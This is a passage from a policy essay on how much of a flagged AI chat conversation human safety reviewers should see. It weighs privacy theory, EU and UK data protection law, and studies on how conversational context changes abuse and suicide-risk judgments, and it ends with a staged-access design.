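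Later results are mixed. In *Digital Confessions* (2024), 286 people talked to either a chatbot or a human. Those who talked to the chatbot feared judgment less but also trusted their partner less, and the two groups rated their disclosures as equally intimate. Only how anonymous people felt directly affected intimacy. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation. Participants were less willing to disclose to a chatbot than to a doctor face to face. The difference between a chatbot and a doctor typing online was not significant, but we can learn little from that comparison because participants in the online doctor group tended to agree that they had been talking to a machine (5.1 on a 7-point scale).

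Most of these studies compare talking to a machine with talking to a person, but a ChatGPT user talks to a machine and a person may read the conversation later. Gratch and colleagues' experiment is closer, but its observer was watching live. In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (2025), Saha describes a study in which some people posted less often and expressed less emotion on social media after learning that researchers were monitoring their accounts. However, Tran and colleagues' participants doubted that their chats would stay private, yet 47 per cent had asked ChatGPT about health and 27 per cent had used it for mental health support. The effect is probably real but modest for most people. It may be larger for people with something frightening to say, but nobody has studied them separately.

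Deterring even a few users from writing could cancel the benefit of reading more. In the invented queue, full reading caught 90 of the 100 real cases, and staged access caught about 86. If five of the 100 users behind those cases kept quiet because they knew reviewers read everything, full reading would catch 90 per cent of the remaining 95, which is also about 86. This assumes that staged access deters nobody, which is generous to staged access. The harm would also go beyond the missed cases, because a distressed person who stops writing loses whatever comfort or advice the chatbot gave them.

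People hold back because of what they expect reviewers to see, so limiting what reviewers see won't prevent this unless users know about the limit and believe it. A company also can't rely on keeping quiet about its reviewers, because Tran and colleagues' participants objected most to being uninformed.

### Two accounts of what is wrong with being read

Many people would object to a stranger reading their chats even if nobody leaked, misused or acted on them. One explanation is contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Tran and colleagues list five things that define a flow: the kind of information, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor may send a diagnosis to a specialist, but sending the same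 diagnosis to the patient's employer breaks the norms of medicine.

A chat with an AI has no settled privacy norms. If it is like a diary, nobody else should read it. If it is like therapy, the therapist may warn others of a serious threat but should keep the rest confidential. If it is like posting on a social network, moderators routinely read flagged material. People use chatbots in all three ways, sometimes within an hour. The therapy comparison gives reviewers the most practical rule, because it lets them read what bears on the danger while protecting unrelated details, such as an affair the user mentioned in passing.

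The theory of contextual integrity implies that the recipient and the purpose should matter a great deal. Tran and colleagues expected this too, but they found no measurable effect of either in their vignette survey. Perhaps users haven't yet formed norms about recipient and purpose for chatbots, or perhaps randomly assembled scenarios are too artificial to bring them out. Designers who want to follow users' norms therefore have no ready source for them.

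The other account appeals to dignity. *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), by the philosopher P. F. Strawson, distinguishes engaging with someone as a person, whom we might resent, thank or argue with, from taking an "objective attitude" to them, as someone to manage, treat or cure. This distinction fits a reviewer's work closely, though Strawson wasn't writing about privacy. The reviewer reads someone's account of their divorce for risk indicators, rates it and moves on to the next conversation. The user was talking to something that at least responded to them, and is now being treated as a case without knowing it. On this view, the user is wronged even if they never find out, and even if the reviewer is kind and careful.

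### When the user would want the reviewer to read on

Someone who is wrongly suspected may want the reviewer to see more. If a novelist's villain describes a bombing and the reviewer is about to call the police, the novelist would surely prefer that the reviewer read the previous chapter first. This is compatible with both accounts. Under contextual integrity, the user's wishes help set the terms on which information is shared. Under the dignity account, a reviewer who judges someone from one sentence treats them more like a case than a reviewer who tries to understand what they meant.

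A fuller reading can help only users the reviewer would otherwise act against. In the invented queue, the first reader drops the flags on 8,500 harmless users, who have nothing to gain from it. Even a suspected user might rather explain themselves than have a stranger read months of their chats. A reviewer considering a ban can often give them that choice. With a possible attack, there may be no time to ask, and asking could warn a dangerous person.

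Ignoring someone can also be disrespectful. If a teenager writes at night that they can't go on, and a reviewer dismisses the conversation unread to protect their privacy, the teenager is left alone with the problem. I doubt many people would call that respect. The dignity account has to allow for this, because treating someone as a person includes responding when they are in trouble. It does rule out reading further once the reviewer knows enough to respond.

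The argument is weaker for an adult who chose to confide in a chatbot because it would not call anyone. They may have good reasons, such as having once been hospitalized against their will, and overriding their wishes for their own good needs more justification than doing so to protect someone else. When a user threatens another person, the case for reading on rests on the possible victim's interests, whether or not the user would welcome it.

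### Does a machine reader do the same harm?

Software scans far more conversations than people read. In a 2005 Washington Post article about government surveillance, the American judge Richard Posner argued that sifting by computer does not in itself invade privacy, because a computer is not a sentient being, and that such sifting keeps most private data from being read by people. His argument has some merit, since a classifier doesn't gossip, recognise a neighbour or look people up out of curiosity. The virtual-interviewer experiment also suggests that people feel less judged when they think only a machine is listening. And a chatbot has to process every word to reply, so running a second program over the same text may seem to add little intrusion.

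The second program has a different purpose, though. The chatbot uses the text to answer the user, while the classifier uses it to decide whether to report them, which contextual integrity treats as a different flow of information. Machine reading can also lead to most of the other harms. Its results can leak, and it starts the process that may end with the police at the door. Posner was writing about programs that picked out names and phone numbers, whereas a current model can infer from a few paragraphs that someone is pregnant or in debt. Users may also still say less. Participants in the experiment relaxed because they thought no person was watching, and a user who knows that the machine passes alarming remarks to a human has less reason to relax.

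On the dignity account, it is not obvious whether being read by a person or a program is worse. A program that sorts people by risk only treats them as cases, while a human reviewer can at least understand what they meant. But most people would probably mind one stranger reading their chat more than a program scanning it.

The number of conversations affected still matters. In the earlier example, the software scanned a million conversations and reviewers received about one in a hundred. If being scanned is even a hundredth as bad as being read by a person, scanning does as much total harm as human review, and showing reviewers less text won't reduce the harm from scanning.

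## Check what the law requires and forbids reviewers to see

In the EU and the UK, data protection law limits how much reviewers may see and, for some decisions, also sets a minimum. The limit comes from data minimisation, a principle in Article 5(1)(c) of both the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, which says the personal information a company uses must be adequate, relevant and limited to what its purpose requires. The minimum comes from the rules on automated decisions, which restrict what a company may do to someone when no person has played a meaningful part in the decision.

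### The ceiling: no more than the decision needs

The principle doesn't specify how many turns a reviewer may see. The most practical guidance is *How do we ensure data minimisation in our content moderation?* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO wrote it mainly for services where users see each other's posts, such as forums. A chatbot company can therefore use it only as a model for reviewing private chats, but the law behind it still binds the company.

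Before any conversation is flagged, the company must be clear about what personal information its decisions are likely to need, and when. It should write this down with reasons and keep it under review. For example, a chatbot company might list only the user's question and the reply as necessary for correcting the AI, but would include location for a police referral.

When a flag arrives, the reviewer starts with the content alone. The ICO says this is enough for an accurate decision in many cases, and in those cases the company must not use anything else from the account. Otherwise, the reviewer may look at the user's earlier posts, past violations, interactions or interests, provided the company can show that it needs them and has no less intrusive option. In the ICO's example, a moderator who can't judge a flagged post consults the company's guidelines and applies to see the user's earlier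 posts in the thread and their moderation history, and the company logs the access.

"The content" is harder to define in a chat, where a turn such as "yes, tonight" doesn't make sense by itself, as a forum post often does. The ICO's example treats earlier posts in the thread as extra information, so a chatbot reviewer should probably have a reason for reading earlier turns. But a company could fairly argue that an answer and the question before it are both part of the content.

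In its full guidance, the ICO (2024) uses "must" for legal requirements, "should" for what it expects unless there is a good reason to do otherwise, and "could" for options. Companies must limit what they give outside moderators. They should train reviewers, make sure reviewers know when to escalate a case, and consider pseudonymisation. They could use an interface that shows only the content at first and lets reviewers apply to see more. UK law therefore requires a company to limit what reviewers see, but doesn't require staged access.

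A company would find it hard to defend showing reviewers every flagged conversation in full for ordinary rule-breaking. It would probably rely on "legitimate interests", one of the legal grounds for using personal information, and the ICO says that ground is not available if the company can reasonably achieve the same result less intrusively. In the invented queue, staged access caught about four fewer of the 100 real cases than full reading did. A regulator might well call that the same result if the cases were spam, but missing four more planned shootings would be a different result and would give the company an argument for reading more. The company would need real figures to support that argument. Those figures belong in the data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks that the ICO says companies must complete before they start moderating content.

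Data minimisation also requires the information to be adequate, so a company can't cite privacy as its reason for showing reviewers so little that they have to guess. The ICO adds that a company is unlikely to be treating users fairly if it judges them inaccurately.

### The floor: more than a score

Article 22 of the EU regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends does not avoid the restriction. Europe's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review" (Rijo, *Explaining automated decision-making*, 2026).

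Rijo also describes a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Similar reasoning might apply to a chatbot company that buys danger scores from a vendor and nearly always follows them.

The UK has moved away from the EU rule. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, fully in force from 5 February 2026. A company may now let software make most significant decisions alone, as long as it tells the person, lets them respond and contest the decision, and provides human intervention if they ask. The rule is much stricter for sensitive categories of information, including health, where the company needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. In the second case, the decision must also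 be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A self-harm flag is an inference about someone's health, so a company would find it hardest to do without a human reviewer for these flags.

In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026; ADM is automated decision-making), the ICO says the reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system's limits, and consider the data and factors behind the decision. The reviewer should review every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. In one of the ICO's examples, a human resources manager reviews an employee's clocking-in data before issuing a warning for lateness.

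A reviewer who sees only a score such as "violence: 0.93" and two buttons may have full authority to press either one, but can't consider data they haven't seen. A written verdict such as "user is planning an attack" is little better if the reviewer can't check it against what the user wrote.

On this reading, the minimum a reviewer must see depends on what the software used to raise the flag. A single sentence may be enough if it alone raised the flag, but if the software flagged forty turns of mounting anger, a reviewer who sees only the last turn misses most of the basis for the flag. The ICO doesn't say that the reviewer must read everything the software analyzed. Still, a company will find it harder to justify showing reviewers a short excerpt if it lets its software search a user's whole history.

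These criteria could change. The ICO's page is a consultation draft, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* report of 13 November 2026 still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code on the same subject is also coming, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

The floor applies only to significant decisions, but an account ban can be one. In October 2026, the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported a penalty against the company for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. The drivers lost their Uber income while they were locked out. Uber has appealed. Most people would lose less if a chatbot company banned them, but someone who depends on the chatbot for paid work could lose a lot. The ICO advises companies that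 can't reliably identify such people to apply the safeguards to everyone. A police referral can end in an arrest, so it very likely counts as a significant decision too.

### The AI Act, appeals and crisis protocols

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act describes human oversight in more detail, but it covers only AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended up to July 2026. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

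The requirement doesn't apply yet. After the 2026 amendments, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Checking consumer chats for danger does not clearly fit either group. A general-purpose chatbot could still become high-risk, for example if its provider promotes it for recruitment. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines a provider may not avoid this classification just by excluding such uses in its terms of service. But the required oversight would then cover the chatbot's use in recruitment, not the review of flagged chats.

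Article 14 is still a useful model. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For a safety reviewer, design includes the order in which the screen shows information. A reviewer who sees "high risk" in red before reading the chat may find it hard to read neutrally, even if they know about automation bias. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. In most cases, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A chatbot company could adopt that rule for police referrals.

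Under the UK's new articles, a user can contest a significant decision that software made alone and ask for a person to intervene. The person reviewing the appeal needs to see both the user's explanation and the text it is meant to explain. The EU's Digital Services Act, under which OpenAI and Anthropic publish moderation reports, has separate rules on appeals.

California's SB 243 and later US state laws require companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol. This requirement doesn't determine what a reviewer may see, or even whether there is a reviewer, since software can show a suicidal user a helpline number without anyone reading the chat.

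### Telling users that people may read their chats

The ICO says companies must tell users why they use personal information in moderation, what kinds they use, what decisions they make with it, how long they keep it and whether they share it. The explanation must be easy to find and understand. Companies must also not use the information in ways people would not expect. A company that says only that it "processes content for safety" would struggle to argue that its users expected a person to read about their divorce.

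The company still has this duty if it hides the user's name from the reader. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that the duty to inform applies when the company collects the data, whether or not the recipient can identify anyone, as Constantin reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Her article is about the contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies, but the reasoning would cover safety reviewers too. When the news site 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats, the company eventually pointed to a help page. It is doubtful that this is enough if few users open the page.

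Users in the UK can also ask what happened to their own chats. According to the ICO, the right of access covers information a company generates through moderation, including the outcome, unless an exemption applies. Someone whose chat a reviewer read and dismissed may therefore be able to find out, even if the company never notified them. Few people will ask, though, because they have no reason to suspect that a reviewer read their chat.

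| Rule | Does it bind an AI chat service? | What it means for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation (EU and UK) | Yes | See no more than the decision needs, but enough to judge accurately |
| ICO guidance on content moderation | No, it is a model | Start with the content and open more only for a reason |
| EU Article 22 | Yes, for significant decisions | Make a real decision, with more to go on than a score |
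| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, for significant decisions | As in the EU, but software may decide alone more often, except on health and other sensitive data |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Only if the system is high-risk, and not before December 2027 | Be able to interpret and overrule the software |
| Duty to inform users (EU and UK) | Yes | Read only chats whose authors the company has told |

### A self-harm flag in the UK

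Suppose an adult in Leeds spends an evening telling a chatbot about a dispute at work. In turn 52 they write, "I won't be here on Monday", and the software flags a suicide risk.

By then the company should have finished its impact assessment and listed what reviewers may open for this kind of flag. It also needs a legal ground for reading the chat, probably legitimate interests, and a second legal condition because the chat may reveal something about the user's health. The ICO suggests that the condition for safeguarding people at risk may fit.

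The reviewer first opens the flagged turn and the chatbot's message before it, identified by a reference number instead of a name. The flagged sentence could be about suicide or about leaving a job, and the reviewer can't tell which from its content alone.

The reviewer then records that reason and opens the earlier turns, working backwards. Turn 49 may show that the user has just resigned and that Friday is their last day. In that case the reviewer dismisses the flag without reading the opening turns or any other chat. But if the user has written about saying goodbye to their children, the reviewer has grounds to read more.

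The reviewer then sees the account details that affect the response, such as whether the user is under 18 and whether the software has raised a self-harm flag before. The reviewer may open another conversation to answer a specific question, such as whether the user got help after the last flag. Browsing months of chats for general context would fail the ICO's test, because the reviewer couldn't say what information in those chats was necessary for the decision.

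Reviewers need a user's name and location only when they believe the user is in immediate danger, so that emergency services can find the user. In *What is content moderation and how does it use personal information?*, the ICO describes a service that shares a user's details with the emergency services in such a case. The ICO says that both the original analysis and the referral need a lawful basis and a condition for processing health data.

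Suppose the company had shown the reviewer only a score of 0.93 and a button to send help. The reviewer might have sent an ambulance to someone who had just resigned from their job. Under the ICO's draft criteria, pressing the button would probably not have counted as meaningful involvement, so the company would have had to meet the stricter UK rule on automated decisions that use health data.

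## Estimate how much the surrounding conversation changes the judgment

In the Leeds example, an earlier turn could show that "I won't be here on Monday" referred to a resignation, not suicide. Reviewers should routinely see earlier turns if these often reverse such judgments, but if they seldom do, most of that reading exposes the user without changing the judgment. There appears to be no public data on how often this happens in flagged chatbot conversations, but several research teams have had people judge the same social media message with and without what came before it.

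### Four experiments

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) took 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. They asked two groups of crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the title of the discussion and the comment before it. The groups disagreed on 13 comments, about 5 per cent. The group that saw the context judged nine of these toxic and the other four not toxic.

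Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, ran a larger version with 10,000 random comments from news sites. Again, one group of raters saw the previous comment and another did not. The yes-or-no verdict stayed the same for 94.7 per cent of the comments. But when raters saw the previous comment, the share who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3 per cent of comments and rose for 9.6 per cent. One of the paper's examples is the post "Keep the hell out", which sounds hostile on its own but answers a question about a film's title.

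The effect was bigger on Twitter. For *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had crowd workers label 8,018 tweets as abusive or not after reading the earlier tweets in the thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the tweets alone. Workers called 10 per cent of the tweets abusive when they saw the thread and 18 per cent when they saw only the tweet. Much of the difference came from tweets with swear words, which workers were very likely to label abusive when they saw them alone, and much less likely to when they could see that two friends were joking.

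For *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), Yu, Blanco and Hong searched Reddit for hate words and collected a non-random sample of 6,846 comments that either contained one or replied to a comment that did. Workers sorted each comment into hate, neutral, or counter-hate, which means objecting to someone else's hate. The paper's percentages imply that judgments changed for about 38 per cent of comments when workers saw the previous one, although its abstract says they changed for most. Counter-hate was especially hard to recognise alone. Of the comments labelled counter-hate in context, 55 per cent had looked neutral without context and 19 per cent had looked hateful. A reviewer who sees only part of a conversation could similarly misjudge a chatbot user who pastes in a threat from an ex-partner and asks how to respond.

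### Flagged messages are not average messages

The two random samples suggest that context changes the judgment about one time in twenty. But reviewers see messages that the software passed on because they looked bad, so a more useful figure is how many of the messages that look bad on their own turn out to look harmless in context.

In the Wikipedia experiment, raters who saw the comments alone called only 11 of the 250 toxic, and four of those were no longer rated toxic when context was shown. For the tweets, *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) counts 1,070 changed labels, 81 per cent of them from toxic to non-toxic. Those toxic to non-toxic changes account for about 59 per cent of the tweets that workers had called abusive when they saw them alone.

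The news comments show the widest gap. According to Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, the original raters called 7.2 per cent of them toxic, and the raters who saw the previous comment called only 1.2 per cent toxic. At least five-sixths of the comments that looked toxic alone must therefore have lost the label. (The fall of six percentage points is slightly more than the 5.3 per cent of verdicts that changed in the original paper, probably because the two papers draw the line between toxic and non-toxic differently.)

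| Experiment | Verdicts that changed, out of all messages | Messages judged bad alone but not in context |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, Wikipedia | 5% | 4 of 11 |
| Xenos and colleagues, news comments | 5% | At least five-sixths |
| Menini and colleagues, Twitter | 13% | About 59% |
| Yu and colleagues, Reddit | About 38% | About 36% |

The two columns differ so much because most messages in a random sample are harmless with or without context, and they far outnumber the few for which context matters.

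The right-hand column overstates the effect of context, however, because raters disagree even when they see the same thing. If one small panel condemns a message, a second will sometimes clear it just because the first was unusually harsh. Having a second panel also rate the messages without context would show how many reversals are due to chance. The news comments are the most doubtful case, because the original labels came from ten raters per comment and the later ones from five whom the researchers had selected for accuracy. Some of the fall from 7.2 to 1.2 per cent may be due to this change in raters.

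The best check comes from the tweets, where a member of Anuchitanukul's team read all 1,070 cases in which the label changed and sorted them by cause. In 55 per cent, the reader needed the context. In 21 per cent, the label workers gave without the thread was wrong, but a careful reader could have got it right from the tweet alone. Another 14 per cent were too unclear to settle, and in 10 per cent the context misled the workers into a worse answer. This is one person's opinion, but if the 55 per cent also holds for the tweets that lost the abusive label, context correctly cleared about a third of the tweets that looked abusive on their own.

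A third is a reasonable first guess for abusive language, but it is probably too high for what reviewers gain by reading the rest of a flagged chat. The experiments compared a thread with a single message, whereas an excerpt already includes the nearest turns. Some flagging software also considers the surrounding conversation, as OpenAI says its own does, so it may already have let through the messages that one earlier turn would explain. In the invented queue, reviewers who saw only an excerpt acted on 575 conversations, and we assumed that full reading would spare 297 of the harmless users among them, or about half of the 575. On this evidence, that assumption overstated the benefit of full reading.

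### Why context raises some ratings and lowers others

The Wikipedia and Twitter experiments agree more than their overall results suggest, although context increased the number of messages judged toxic in the first and reduced it in the second. About 4 per cent of the Wikipedia comments that looked harmless alone were judged toxic in context, as were about 3 per cent of the harmless-looking tweets. In both experiments, a much larger share of the messages that looked toxic alone were judged harmless in context. But 239 of the 250 Wikipedia comments looked harmless to begin with, so even a small percentage of them outnumbered the four that changed from toxic to harmless. Among the Reddit comments that the researchers found using hate words, about 15 per cent of those that looked neutral alone were judged hateful in context, as one would expect from a sample selected that way.

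The starting mix doesn't explain everything. In a larger Wikipedia sample, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that workers called 0.6 per cent of comments toxic without context and 1.5 per cent toxic with it, although the two groups judged different comments. Wikipedia editors may be more inclined to insult each other politely, while friends on Twitter may swear more. Readers would then need the previous comment to notice the sarcasm on Wikipedia and to see that nobody is angry on Twitter.

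*A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023) uses the sample that most resembles a queue of flags, 1,500 Reddit comments that moderators had already removed. One group of workers saw only the comment, and another also saw the title and image of the post it answered. Workers with context judged more of the samples toxic, which seems to contradict the idea that context mainly clears suspicious messages, but they had to judge the comment, title and image as a whole, so an offensive picture could raise the rating of a mild comment. Moderators also remove comments for reasons other than abuse, such as bringing politics into a football forum. Raters who described themselves as right-leaning found significantly less of the content toxic.

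Context can also reveal abuse that isn't apparent from a single message. For *Introducing CAD*, Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) asked trained annotators to read whole Reddit threads, about 25,000 entries, and record whether each label depended on something earlier in the thread. For the main kinds of abuse, roughly a quarter to a third of the labels did. In one example, a user writes about wanting to shoot members of some group and another replies "Go do it!", which would seem harmless to a reviewer who saw only the reply.

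All of this evidence concerns people talking to each other. In a chatbot conversation, the previous message comes from the AI, which rarely insults the user or makes private jokes with them. Something the user wrote earlier, perhaps much earlier, more often explains a worrying turn. Experiments that show raters only the previous message may therefore underestimate how far back a chatbot reviewer has to look.

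### More context only helps if people read it

In early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers all the preceding comments, but the workers tended to ignore them. The researchers then cut the context to the previous comment and a title. They also asked whether the previous comment was more toxic, less toxic or about the same, which workers couldn't answer without reading it. Yu and colleagues showed the previous comment first and made workers wait a few seconds before the comment they had to judge appeared.

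These workers earned a few cents per judgment (five in the Reddit experiment, where the researchers blocked people who averaged less than five seconds a task). Such conditions probably hide some of the effect of context, because workers who skip the earlier comments answer as if they had never received them. Trained reviewers have more reason to read carefully, but a team with a backlog is also tempted to skip the earlier messages.

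How much does each additional message contribute? The tweets allow a rough comparison, because their threads varied in length.

| Earlier tweets in the thread | Called abusive alone | Called abusive in context | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 12% | 42% |
| Two to five | 18% | 10% | 47% |
| Six or more | 14% | 6% | 56% |

Menini and colleagues report that workers called only 6 per cent of tweets abusive when the thread contained more than five earlier ones. Tweets in long threads already looked milder when workers saw them alone, so the extra context can explain only part of the difference between 12 and 6 per cent. Most of the relative fall appears with just one earlier tweet. However, the rows contain different tweets. It would be a better test to give workers the same tweet with one, then three, then ten earlier messages, but nobody did this.

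Research on software suggests a similar amount. In *Graphically Speaking*, Nouri, Cointet and Clavel (2025) built an automatic detector for abuse on Reddit and varied how much of the thread it used. It did best with a median of five comments and a maximum of twelve. This is weak evidence about reviewers, because more text can make a detector less accurate for technical reasons that don't apply to people. Still, both results suggest that a handful of nearby messages provides most of the context needed to judge abusive language.

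### An AI model may react to context in the opposite way

A company could measure the effect of context cheaply by having an AI model label its flags twice, once with the surrounding turns and once without, but Yue and Vance give a reason to distrust the result. They studied how strongly toxicity spreads from a comment to its replies, using both human raters and AI labellers. According to raters who saw each reply alone, a reply was 2.48 times as likely to be toxic if the comment it answered was toxic. For raters who could also see that comment, the figure was 3.36. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku did the labelling, showing it the comment lowered the figure from 1.46 to 1.24. Seeing a toxic comment apparently made the model less likely to label a toxic reply as toxic.

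Haiku also tended to mistake directness for hostility. It flagged 12 per cent of the harmless news comments that didn't contain "you" or a form of it, and 51 per cent of those that contained four or more. Showing the model the previous comment didn't fix this. The problem may matter less for chatbots, because in a set of chatbot conversations Haiku was not more likely to flag a harmless turn just because it contained "you". But a company that wants to know how context affects its reviewers will have to test them.

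### Suicide risk, from one post or from three

Insults are a poor model for a self-harm flag. *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset* (Li and Zhao, 2025) comes closer, with 500 cases from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, each made up of three posts by one user. Two annotators rated the latest post on a four-level scale that runs from no explicit suicidal statement to an attempt. They then rated it again, taking into account the user's two earlier posts and the comments on them. The rating rose in 171 cases (34 per cent) and fell in none.

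The one-sidedness comes largely from the scale. Any mention of a past attempt puts the user at the highest level, however long ago it was, and any mention of past self-harm puts them at the second highest. Once an earlier post mentions an attempt, no later post can lower the rating. The forum also leaves out the people whom context would clear, because those who post there are writing about suicide, whereas the user in Leeds might have been writing about a job. Li and Zhao show that a single post often leaves out serious parts of a person's history, but we can't tell from their data how often that history would reassure a reviewer.

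Reading the history changed a third of the ratings but barely increased agreement between annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80 for single posts and 0.81 with the history. Two reviewers who agree may therefore both be missing the same fact.

Experts can agree about a single message. In *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 20 posts from the same forum on a similar scale. They worked alone from written definitions, without a practice session. Each pair disagreed on only two or three posts, and never by more than one level. However, the sample was small, and the researchers had chosen posts with enough text to support a judgment, which a turn such as "yes, tonight" would not have. The result suggests that a self-contained message and clear definitions can be enough for consistent ratings, but it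 does not show whether those ratings were correct.

There is less evidence about clinicians who read chatbot conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI said that psychiatrists and psychologists had assessed more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies in serious mental health situations, and that their agreement ranged from 71 to 77 per cent. They were judging whether the AI had responded well, not how much danger the user was in, so the figure is mainly relevant to deciding whether to correct the AI. It suggests that even experts who can see what the user wrote will disagree about a sizeable minority of replies, and showing them more of the conversation won't settle disagreements about what makes a good reply.

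Sometimes the flagged conversation isn't enough, as with the question about a shotgun's safety catch before the Florida State University shooting. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which requests look ordinary unless the reader knows about signs of harmful intent in an earlier conversation. An estimate based on nearby messages doesn't cover such cases.

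### When someone can check the answer

Extra context can change a judgment without improving it. In the abuse experiments, nobody knew for certain whether a comment was toxic, and researchers usually treated the judgment made with context as correct. In the suicide studies, nobody tracked what later happened to the users. These experiments measure how often extra text changes people's judgments, which sets a rough upper limit on how many errors it can correct.

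Medicine offers a better test, because a biopsy or later illness can show who was right. *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 studies in which doctors interpreted tests such as X-rays with or without information about the patient. Overall, the doctors were more accurate when they had the information. The benefit was smaller with real clinical details than with details the researchers had invented, presumably because invented histories point to the answer more clearly.

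The medical studies are the best evidence that context can improve judgments as well as change them, but they support giving reviewers the facts that bear on the decision and offer little support for giving them the whole record. A radiologist typically gets a line or two from the referring doctor, who knows the case and has picked out facts such as the patient's age, where it hurts and what the doctor suspects. A reviewer who opens forty turns of a chat has to find the equivalent facts alone, among much that is irrelevant. The wrong details can also bias both radiologists and safety reviewers.

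### A father's photographs

Google's treatment of a father in San Francisco shows what can happen when reviewers judge material without knowing the fact that explains it. Hill (2022) reported the case in the New York Times article *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor*. In February 2021, the father, whom she calls Mark, noticed that his son's penis was swollen. A nurse asked the family to send photographs before a video consultation, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone automatically copied the pictures to his Google account. Google's software flagged them as possible child abuse material, and within days the company disabled the account, which also held his email, contacts and phone service.

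Reviewers seldom need context to tell whether an image is illegal, but this photograph was innocent because the nurse had asked for it, which reviewers could not have learned from the image itself. A Google manager told Hill that the reviewers had not seen any rash or redness, which means they had looked for a medical explanation in the photograph, the only place they could.

Reading more of the account did not help him. Google found a video from about six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, and counted this against him too. Mark told Hill that he didn't remember the video but that it sounded like a private family moment. The wider search had exposed something intimate without turning up the fact that mattered.

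The police saw far more. They obtained Mark's searches, location history, messages, photographs and videos from Google, and the investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Full access wasn't needed to learn the decisive fact, which Mark could state in a sentence. He explained in his appeal against the ban that his son had had an infection. Google rejected the appeal and refused to restore the account even after the police had cleared him.

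## Show an excerpt first and more on request

Staged access can spare users the kind of wide search that Google made of the father's account. The first excerpt only has to let the reviewer decide the easy flags and recognise which others require seeing more of the conversation.

### Choosing the opening excerpt

When one turn raises the flag, the company can build the excerpt around it. Earlier turns usually show what the user meant, and later ones show whether the user took it back, treated it as a joke or went further. In the experiments on abusive messages, the nearest few messages provided most of the useful context. A reasonable starting point is therefore the flagged turn, the four turns before it and the two after. No public study appears to have tested this on chatbot conversations, where the explanation may come much earlier than the flagged turn.

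Reviewers read the opening excerpt for every flag. In the example of 10,000 flags, each turn added to be safe would mean reading 8,505 more turns from conversations that the first reader dropped. Turns that help only in doubtful cases should appear only at the second stage, especially those near the end of a long chat, where users tend to disclose more. A UK company that follows the Information Commissioner's content-first rule might start with two turns, as in the Leeds example, and let reviewers open the other five if they record a reason.

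The excerpt should include the AI's replies, because the reviewer needs them to understand the user's short answers and to judge the AI. But the replies can be long, and they may repeat private details from much earlier in the chat. The AI may also have misread the user, and a reviewer who sees "it sounds as if you are planning to hurt him" may adopt that reading. One compromise is to show the replies just before and after the flagged turn in full and shorten the others to a line or two, which the reviewer can expand.

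If the software flags a conversation while the user is still typing, there are no later turns to show. The reviewer should judge an urgent case on the turns available, but the excerpt should update when new ones arrive, since one of them may matter as much as the Florida woman's later mention of a gun.

When a flag rests on a pattern rather than a single turn, the company can look for the turns that matter most by removing them one at a time and rerunning the classifier. If the score is 0.90 for the whole chat, 0.60 without turn 31 and 0.89 without turn 12, the reviewer should see turn 31. This won't work well for forty turns of mounting anger, because removing any one of them wouldn't change the score much. In that case the reviewer could see every eighth turn, five in all, each with the AI reply before it.

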